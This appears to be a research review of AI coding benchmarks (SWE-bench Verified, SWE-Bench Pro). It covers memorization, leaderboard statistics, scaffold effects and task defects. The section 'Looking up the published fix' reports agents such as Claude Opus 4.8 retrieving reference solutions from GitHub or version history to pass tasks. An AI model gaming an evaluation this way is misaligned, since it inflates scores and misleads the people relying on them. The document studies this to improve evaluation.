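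A narrow test therefore favors a model that remembers what the developers did, because that model can supply a name that the test requires but that a model can't get from the issue alone. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on Verified, slightly more than the best score had gained in the preceding half-year.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the reference patch and 15 turns to try different prompts, while another model checked that GPT-5 didn't reveal too much. Gemini, given only the task's identifier, produced the corrected line of a Django fix and the line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact change after being given part of one sentence from the issue. OpenAI concludes that all three had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions, but it gives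 only examples and doesn't say how many tasks were affected.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and human judges noted when the model produced details it had not been given. Every model they tested showed clear signs of remembering more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

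In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the project's name and the issue's text, but none of the code, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in Verified. On similar tasks from seven other popular Python projects, the best result was 53% according to the paper's abstract, though its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

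Part of this has innocent explanations. The issue mentions the file in 27% of Verified's tasks. But when Liang and colleagues left out issues that contained file paths or import statements, o3 still reached 70% on Verified, compared with 47% on the other projects. A model trained on Django's code may also identify the file that contains a feature without having seen the fix, as an experienced Django developer could. The comparison with 217 mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects, where o3 reached 59%, is therefore more telling. It is still imperfect, because reviewers removed vague issues from Verified in 2024, which should make its files easier to identify.

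Liang and colleagues also showed models the code just before a changed passage and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one passage of the reference patch exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. A short passage can match by chance, so these figures probably overstate how many patches the models had memorized.

Song ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of nine tasks, in separate sessions. On two of the Django tasks from OpenAI's examples, it produced identical patches all five times, within about six seconds and without any reasoning. On the third example, from the astronomy library Astropy, its patches varied. Repetition alone is weak evidence of memorization, because the model had the issue text, and a short fix suggested by that text would also come out the same each time. Song also mentions a leak unrelated to training. Some copies of the projects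 included later version history, where an agent could look up the fix.

### Does the age of a task matter?

If models had memorized the tasks, they might do better on older ones, whose solutions have been online for longer. Jimenez and colleagues found little sign of this in 2023. For example, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones when it was given the files that needed changing. Liu and colleagues repeated the check with the ten highest-scoring entries on Verified. They report no detectable effect, with a correlation of −0.069 between a task's year and the share of these systems that solved it (95% interval −0.148 to +0.012).

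This doesn't rule out contamination. The tasks were all public by 2023 and the leading entries date from 2025, so the models behind them could have seen every task in training. A task from 2019 may be as familiar to them as one from 2022. The test would be much more informative if some of the tasks were newer than the models. The correlation is also slightly negative, as we would expect from contamination, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

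Chen, Yang and colleagues compared tasks in their familiar form with disguised versions of the same tasks. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions within files, and rewrote some of the code. The program still behaved the same, and the final patch went through the usual tests.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Change in points |
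|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, which may be why its loss is the largest. For the other three models, the researchers also tested each disguise separately. New names accounted for most of the loss, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by two points but didn't lower the scores of GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4-mini, so the models weren't relying much on the exact text of the issue.

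The models also took more actions with the new names. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, though it produced the same patch. For DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.4-mini, more than 80% of the extra actions went into searching and reading the code rather than editing or testing it.

This experiment can't fully separate memory of the answers from knowledge of the projects. Knowing how Django is organized is a real skill that helps anyone who works on it. The new names may also be less informative than the old ones, since it's easier to guess the purpose of `QuerySet` than of `LedgerSuite`. The distinction matters less to a company that wants to use a model on its private code. The model won't know the names in that code either, so the score on the disguised projects is probably the better guide.

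### New tasks every month

The most direct way to address contamination is to use tasks newer than the model. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that anyone could rerun their procedure on recent issues. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench now do this continually.

Chen, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on the 110 SWE-rebench tasks of March 2026, all of which appeared after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.3%), compared with 46.8% on Verified using the same scaffold. Memorization need not explain the whole gap, because the newer tasks may be harder. Verified also went through a review that removed two thirds of the candidate tasks, and that review alone doubled GPT-4o's score. If the newer tasks have had no comparable review, some of the failures will be due to vague issues and unfair tests.

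Disguising the new projects did not change GPT-5.4-mini's score. This supports the view that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks inherently harder. But the result covers only one model, with only 19 successes. If it had lost the same proportion of them as on Verified, about a quarter, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks.

These monthly sets are generally too small to separate models unless their scores are far apart. With 110 tasks and a score of 17%, the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way. The tasks also may not be new to later models, since a model released in the autumn may have trained on issues from March. Scores from different months aren't comparable because the tasks differ.

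New tasks also don't fix the grading. If they use tests from the developers' own pull requests, as the original procedure does, some of those tests will still be narrow, wide or weak.

### Who still reports the score

OpenAI no longer publishes results on Verified and has asked other developers to stop. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark that it later audited too. It also argues for tasks that experts write in private, which are expensive to produce but less likely to leak into training data.

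Others still use the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists results but labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch runs only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own machines. The benchmark's creators still host its leaderboards on the SWE-bench website, where the default view for Verified now shows every model in the same simple scaffold, so that differences between scaffolds don't affect the comparison.

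The older leaderboard, to which anyone could submit a complete system, has hardly grown since September 2025. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries by that month. Companies had submitted 74 of them, including the leader, which scored 76.8%. Liu and colleagues retrieved the results at the end of July 2026 and found 134 submissions, none later than 2025. The best had solved 396 tasks, or 79.2%. A team that consults this leaderboard in late 2026 is therefore comparing systems from 2025 or earlier, as it would be with Aider's.

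## Whether the top ranks on SWE-bench Verified mean anything

The top two entries on the older SWE-bench Verified leaderboard each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and the next six came within 14 tasks of them. A buyer may well read ranks 1 to 8 as a guide to which system is better. SWE-bench's maintainers publish each entry's result on every task, so anyone can check whether the results support that reading. Liu and colleagues used these records to audit 254 entries on four SWE-bench leaderboards, including the 134 on Verified.

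### How many tasks separate the leaders

A task that every system solves adds the same amount to every score, and a task that no system solves adds nothing. Neither can affect the order. Liu and colleagues therefore count only the tasks that some systems in a group solve and others fail, and call this number the effective size of the comparison. For a group S of systems,

n_eff(S) = the number of tasks with 0 < r < |S|,

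where r is the number of systems in the group that solve the task and |S| is the number of systems in the group.

| Highest-scoring entries | Tasks all of them solve | Tasks none of them solves | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |
| 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |

The top ten entries all solve 285 of the 500 tasks and all fail 51, so only the other 164 can separate them. Across all 134 entries, 94% of the tasks separate at least some systems. Verified can therefore easily distinguish a 2023 system from a 2025 one, but it has few tasks left for comparing the best 2025 systems with each other.

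Two systems with the same score could still have different strengths. One might be good at Django and the other at SymPy. To check this, Liu and colleagues use a measure called nesting, the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger system also solved. If A is the set of tasks that the stronger system solved and B is the weaker system's set, then

nesting(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |B|.

Nesting is the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger system also solved. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks and have 378 in common, so their nesting is 378/396 ≈ 0.95. If the first system's successes were spread at random over all 500 tasks, the expected nesting would be 396/500 ≈ 0.79. Among the 16 entries that solved at least 370 tasks, the median nesting is 0.935, compared with a random baseline of 0.774.

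This baseline is easy to exceed because it treats all tasks as equally hard. Any two systems that do better on the same tasks will exceed it, and the weaker entries do so by even more (0.712 against 0.370 for those with 100 to 199 solved tasks). High nesting therefore shows only that the leading systems mostly succeed on the same tasks, not that they work in similar ways.

It also limits what a team can gain by combining systems. If someone could always pick the right patch, the top two entries together would solve 414 tasks, and the top ten would solve 449. Liu and colleagues consider these gains small, but the top ten together would leave 51 tasks unsolved, about half the 104 left by the best single entry. Picking the right patch is difficult because a company with a new bug has no hidden tests. In formal verification, a proof checker can make that choice if the specification is right.

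### Testing the gap between neighbours

When two systems attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree can show which is better. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first system solves and c the number that only the second solves, so that their scores differ by b − c tasks. If neither system is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test calculates how often b + c tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. By the usual convention, the test separates two systems if this probability is below 5%, which requires roughly

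|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c).

Among the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, the median number of tasks that only one of two neighbouring systems solves is 61. With 61 such tasks, one system would have to lead by more than 15 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, since 1.96 × √61 ≈ 15.3. A split of 39 to 22 would be enough, but 38 to 23 would fall just short. The median gap between neighbours is one task, as in a split of 31 to 30. The top two entries are tied, with each solving 18 tasks that the other doesn't.

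The test separates none of the 29 neighbouring pairs and no entries two to five places apart. It is still more sensitive than a test that uses only the two totals, as in Aider's table. With that test, a system that solves 79% of the tasks would need a lead of about 25 tasks rather than 15.

On the original SWE-bench, which Liu and colleagues call the Test split, the same method separates 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. That benchmark has 2,294 tasks, and its 24 entries score from 0.2% to 52.6%, with a median gap of 42 tasks between neighbours. A large benchmark with widely spread scores can support at least part of a ranking.

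It is not very surprising that the test separates none of the 29 pairs of neighbours, because the top thirty entries on Verified lie within 44 tasks of each other, which puts neighbours only 1.5 tasks apart on average. Comparing every entry in the top thirty with every other is more informative. The test separates 194 of these 435 pairs, while we would expect it to separate at most about 22 by chance if all thirty systems were equally good. After the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests, 41 pairs remain. There are therefore real differences within the top thirty, but they show up between entries that are far apart in the table.

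Separating the leaders would take many more tasks of the same kind. Doubling the number of tasks should double both the gap between two models and the number of tasks on which they disagree, while the gap needed to separate them grows only with the square root of the disagreements. For a typical pair of leading neighbours that are not tied, Liu and colleagues estimate that the benchmark would need to be 52 times as large, or about 26,000 tasks. Removing tasks that everyone solves or fails does not help, because those tasks never affected the test. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that separate the top twenty, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but no neighbours became separable.

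### Inseparable systems may still differ

Suppose one system is truly two points better than another, an average lead of ten tasks out of 500, and their outcomes differ on 61 tasks. McNemar's test would detect this difference only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the difference would not be statistically significant, like those on the leaderboard.

The same problem appears if we estimate the size of the lead. With a split of 31 to 30, the 95% interval for the first system's true lead runs from about −14 to +16 tasks, or roughly three points either way. To show that two systems are equivalent, we would have to decide in advance the largest difference that doesn't matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Liu and colleagues set no such limit and don't claim that any of the systems are equal.

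One proposal is to publish tiers instead of ranks. The first tier starts with the highest-scoring entry and includes each entry below it until the test can separate one from that leader. That entry then starts the next tier. Among the top thirty entries, this gives a first tier of eight that solved 382 to 396 tasks, a second of twelve that solved 362 to 378, and a third of ten that solved 352 to 359.

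The boundaries between these tiers depend partly on the rule used to draw them. The last entry of the first tier and the first entry of the second are only four tasks apart, too few for the test to separate them. With the Holm correction there are only two tiers, of 19 and 11 entries. Tiers are still more useful to a buyer than ranks. The scores give no good reason to prefer one of the first eight entries to another, so a buyer can choose among them on price, speed or data protection.

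Chance also affects each run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs on Verified for each combination of three openly available models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning off random word choice did not remove the variation. The strongest of these models, Devstral-2, scored between 61.8% and 65.0% in one scaffold, a range of 16 tasks, while only 14 tasks separate the first and eighth entries on the leaderboard. The leading systems are stronger than Devstral-2 and may vary less, but a second run of each could easily put the first eight in a different order.

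### One model in nine scaffolds

Each leaderboard entry scores a model together with its scaffold, so the same model can appear many times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on Verified with nine scaffolds and solves between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries span only 8.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 has a range of 19.8 points across eight scaffolds, and GPT-4o has a range of 15.6 points across six.

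We can't correct for this by working out how many points each scaffold adds, because that depends on the model. An agent from the software company EPAM did better than Agentless, a scaffold with a fixed sequence of steps, when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but worse when both used GPT-4o. The difference between their scores changed by about 75 tasks, far more than chance would explain.

These figures come from entries that different teams chose to submit, so they don't isolate the effect of the scaffold. Teams differ in skill and budget, and their tools change. Three entries that combine EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the leaderboard's labels don't always include a date, so part of the 29.8 points may come from the model.

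*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compares three recent models in three scaffolds, using the same 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro and the same limit of 50 minutes per task. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
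| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Changing the scaffold changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than two points. Inkling scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. It solved 18 tasks only in Pi and 66 only in OpenCode, a difference of 48, and a difference of about 18 would have been statistically significant under McNemar's test.

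Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in success each factor explained. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. Most of the rest was variation between individual attempts. A small share doesn't mean that a factor is negligible, since Inkling and Kimi K3 differ by 12 points in Pi even though the model's share is also small. In this experiment, the model accounted for about nine times as much of the variance as the scaffold.

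These results are compatible with the much larger range on Verified. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks, so even a perfect scaffold could have added only about four points. Inkling had more room to improve, and its scores varied more. The scaffolds also had more in common than those on Verified, where entries from 2023 to 2025 include simple retrieval programs, fixed sequences of steps and teams of agents. One team ran everything under one protocol, so the scores were not affected by differences in budget and skill between submitters.

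Newer models may also depend less on their scaffold, but the evidence is mixed. In the SWE-Nexus comparison described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11 points lower in Cline than in Claude Code. Under controlled conditions, Bjarnason and colleagues found a larger gap for Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% in their own minimal scaffold and 34.9% in the R2E-Gym scaffold. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, scored three points higher there than in the minimal scaffold.

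A likely explanation is that large losses occur when a scaffold doesn't suit the model. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built one scaffold at Amazon Web Services and adjusted it slightly for each family of models. For example, they gave GPT models a patch format suited to them for edits, and gave Grok files without line numbers because it tended to confuse the numbers with the text. With this scaffold, the models matched or exceeded 61 of 66 published scores on four benchmarks. If a general scaffold with small adjustments can do this, most of these models don't need an elaborate one. But a team using a model in its own scaffold still has to test the two together, because a leaderboard can't show whether they fit.

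The scaffold can change the cost even when it hardly changes the score. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

### Who submits entries, and what they disclose

In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) traced the origin of the 99 entries on Verified in July 2025. Companies had submitted 65 of them, universities 20, company-university partnerships 7, and university spin-offs 4. Submitters did not have to explain how they obtained their results, so the researchers searched papers, company websites and LinkedIn posts for descriptions. The best source was a scientific article for 40 entries and a blog post for 38, while three entries had no description at all.

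In their newer study of 133 entries, Martinez and Franch found open-source code for 97% of the entries from individual universities, 45% of those from small companies and 32% of those from large listed companies. The leader at the time came from a listed company. A buyer may therefore be unable to run a top entry or even find out how it works.

Often it isn't clear which model an entry used. Liu and colleagues found a single usable model label for only 61 of the 134 entries. They could not place the other 73 in their comparison of models and scaffolds, which is another reason to treat the ranges above as rough.

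SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a summary of the project's public repository, reports that submitters must provide their patches, logs and records of what the agent did. It also reports that since 18 November 2025, Verified has accepted only entries from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications. The restriction should make new entries easier to check, but it excludes most of the companies that had supplied the top scores, which helps explain why the leaderboard stopped growing.

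Developers now report much higher scores outside the old leaderboard. Gupta and colleagues measured 96.6% for Claude Opus 5 on Verified, close to the published 96.0% and 17 points above the leaderboard's best entry. Their result is also well above the 83.6% ceiling calculated earlier for a model without inside knowledge, so memorized solutions may have contributed.

The leaderboard view that runs every model in mini-swe-agent avoids most provenance problems. But that scaffold changes too, and according to the SWE-bench website, results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool-calling interface. Epoch AI also made a major upgrade to its own scaffold for Verified in February 2026, so newer models may have an advantage over those it tested earlier.

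### Memory, time limits and missing tasks

An agent runs programs while it works, so its score can depend on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Anthropic ran the same model, scaffold and tasks in six settings that differed only in computing resources. The score was six points higher with no resource limits than in the strictest setting, where the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

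Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above three times, agents began to solve tasks with methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistical task, some models start by installing large software packages and run out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and don't need the packages. The memory limit therefore affects both the scores and which models do well.

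The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench tasks ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Even that increase equals about eight tasks on Verified, more than half the gap between the first and eighth entries. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the settings are known and match.

Time limits can matter more. Gupta and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench 2 with its usual limits on time and memory and again without them, and most models gained roughly 5 to 10 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 73.9% to 83.1% and moved ahead of GPT-5.3, which rose from 75.1% to 80.7%, although the gap between them was within the margin of error both times. Most of the gains came from a few tasks on which models repeatedly ran out of time. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached the 50-minute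 limit, but 65 of those passed with the patch they had by then, so more time could have added at most two points.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task, a limit the leading models rarely or never reach. Its developers now treat any change in computing resources as a new version of the benchmark and require everyone to rerun their systems.

Some scores don't cover the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of Verified's 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems. If a model solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it does on the missing 23. That range is wider than the gap between the first and last entries in the top tier.

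## SWE-Bench Pro: a replacement that had to be repaired

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. Later that year, a team from the AI companies Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. The best systems now solve more than 99% of the 642 remaining tasks.

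### Longer tasks and written requirements

Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, released the benchmark in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. They left out tasks that small, and their reference patches change an average of 107 lines in about four files. The tasks come from business applications and developer tools in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

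The grading works as it does on Verified, but the model gets much more information. It receives a rewritten problem statement in place of the original issue, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. In the pylint task described earlier, those names would have included `get_annotation`.

One task comes from Open Library, a project that aims to have a web page for every book. The model must add Google Books as a source of book data when Amazon has none. The requirements name the function to write, `stage_from_google_books`, and list ten fields it must save, such as title and publisher. If Google returns more than one book for an ISBN, the program must log a warning and save nothing.

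GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% with only the problem statement. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives when the model isn't given the details the tests check for. That probably explains much of the drop, but a detailed list of requirements also gives the model part of the design, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

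Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark, cites the same Google Books task as an example of over-specification. The task's instructions are 6,008 characters long and mention about 39 names from the code, a level of detail few programmers would put in a request to a colleague. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their setting tests whether a model can carry out a detailed description, not whether it can resolve an ambiguous one. This may matter less to a team that already writes detailed specifications, as in formal verification, than to one that works from vague bug reports.

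### Copyleft and private code

The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Scale AI keeps a second set of 858 tasks, from 12 other open-source projects, private so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks. The remaining 276 tasks come from 18 private codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. It publishes scores for this commercial set but not the code.

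Two features were meant to resist contamination. All the open-source projects have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The startups' code was not on the public internet.

The licence is only a deterrent, and it doesn't seem to have been enough. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) quotes OpenAI's note beside GPT-5.5's score on the public set that AI labs have seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar footnote about Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

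Private code protects much better against contamination. Morph, a company that sells access to AI models, relayed scores from Scale AI's leaderboards in September 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the private commercial set, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% and 43.4%. Contamination could explain these gaps, but so could harder code, and outsiders can't inspect the private tasks to find out. The private tasks may also have the same kinds of defects as the public ones.

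### From 23.3% to 80.3%

According to OpenAI, frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months. The first figure matches GPT-5's score at medium effort when Deng and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 turns (a turn is one action by the model and its result) or $2 of model use. They also report scores for a setting that, according to Morph, allowed 250 turns and had no cost limit.

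| Model | At most 50 turns and $2 | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |

The larger budget added 16 points to GPT-5's score and 25 to Claude Sonnet 4's, which moved Sonnet 4 from eight points behind GPT-5 to one point ahead. The best model with the larger budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 43.6%. The rise from that score to 80.3% is about 37 points rather than 57. That is still a large gain in well under a year, but some of it came from models looking up the answers.

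### The audit of July 2026

OpenAI began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task. It flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set, and the flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the public set.

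OpenAI sorts the defects into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests require a particular implementation that the task doesn't mention.
- Underspecified prompts leave out behaviour that the tests check and that a model can't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check so little that an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

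The first two are new names for the narrow and wide tests of Verified. The last is a particular risk for a benchmark with detailed written requirements. In another Open Library task, the model must write a function that turns table-of-contents entries into text. The instructions specify every character of the output, with one space before a vertical bar. The hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

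The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers found them in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best system's score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks, but if 200 were broken, only 531 were sound. It must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers' count is right. Low-coverage tests make this easy, and a model can also guess an unstated detail, remember it or find it online. We can't correct a score by subtracting the broken tasks, because some of them lower it and others raise it.

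A later study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), found even more tests that are too strict. Aggarwal and Hu asked two AI models whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write from the description would pass the tests, and counted a task as overspecified only if both answers were no. They found that 258 of the public Pro tasks (35%) and 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) were overspecified. By this measure, Pro was worse than Verified, the benchmark it replaced, even though Pro has written requirements.

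Aggarwal and Hu tested the method on tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and agents' results. Together, the two models caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They caught only 78% of the known overspecified tasks from Pro, so the 35% may be an underestimate. But the sound tasks all came from Verified, and the false-alarm rate on Pro could be higher.

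OpenAI did not name another benchmark when it withdrew its recommendation. It repeated its call for tasks that experts write specifically for testing models.

### Looking up the published fix

The solution to each public task is on the internet. Early versions of the test environment also contained it in the project's version history, as some copies of Verified's projects did. An agent with access to the internet or that history can copy the fix without having seen it in training.

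Dan and colleagues, who made the repaired version of the benchmark, found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points of its score on the public set.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a similar study by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models. An AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The auditor concluded that the agent had done so in 63% of the successful attempts. Cursor then removed the version history, restricted internet access and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and that of Cursor's own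 Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

A model that retrieves a fix may also be able to write one. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 400 successful attempts, but its score fell by only about 100 tasks, so it could apparently solve most of them itself. In Dan and colleagues' test, about two thirds of the copied successes also remained successes. Still, a difference of 14 or 16 points is far larger than the gap between neighbouring systems on most leaderboards.

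Retrieval also affects models unequally, which is worse for a ranking than a uniform error. Opus 4.8 led Composer 2.5 by 12 points before the restrictions and by 19 afterwards. Jain found that GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. The size of the effect also depends on the instructions, since agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor has an interest in the subject because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model lost the most.

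Zheng, Shang and colleagues built a separate repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. Dan and colleagues describe it as blocking a list of code-hosting sites and hiding the test files. Under these restrictions, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 of its failures became passes. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the net loss was 23 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu report that the project also revised 102 of 119 publicly reported problem tasks to make them fairer, including 75 with overly narrow tests.

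Some evaluators had already taken precautions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) removed the version history and blocked GitHub for its leaderboard, but warned that the official test environments might remain open. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a scientific model, also altered the official environment so that agents could not find the solution in the version history. Published scores on the same benchmark therefore come from different conditions. Morph lists a developer-reported score of 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is close to Cursor's restricted result and far below its unrestricted one.

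In June 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the change moved GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at 73.

Looking up an existing fix is often sensible in real work, such as when a company's program fails because of a known fault in an open-source library. But a new fault in the company's own code has no published fix, so a score that counts retrieved fixes overstates how well a model will repair it.

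### How V2 repaired the tasks

Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks to make SWE-Bench Pro V2, the version used in the comparison of scaffolds above. An automated audit flagged 387 tasks, which engineers revised to make the instructions match the tests. In the first of two further audits for remaining defects, an AI agent compared the instructions with the tests and the reference patch. In the second, four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and an AI judge decided whether each failure was due to the model or the task. The second audit caught 39 apparently defective tasks that the first had missed, because some problems show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution that fails the tests.

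Together these two audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking every flag. They repaired 68 tasks, left 43 as they were and discarded 89. A final review led to smaller changes in 340 others.

One of the repaired tasks comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for known security problems. The model has to add a feature that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application in a folder called `Sample.app` whose name the program can't read, and the test passes only if the list shows `Sample`. The original instructions were to keep names exactly as the system returned them, apart from surrounding spaces, so some agents reported `Sample.app` and failed. The developers' own patch removes the `.app` ending, which the instructions never mentioned.

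The new instructions tell the model to use the folder's name without `.app`. No system had solved the task in the earlier runs. After the repair, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved it, with the hidden test unchanged.

For every repair, the instructions had to state any new behaviour that a test checks, but not how the reference patch produces it. The engineers didn't loosen tests to fit the instructions. To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

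The table shows the main defect in each of the 480 tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
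| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total is 66% of the public set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but technical faults make up over half of it. Many of the tasks with these faults needed only a change to the grading software so that it ran the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. The three kinds of defect that match OpenAI's categories (unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests) account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the set, which is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent-assisted review.

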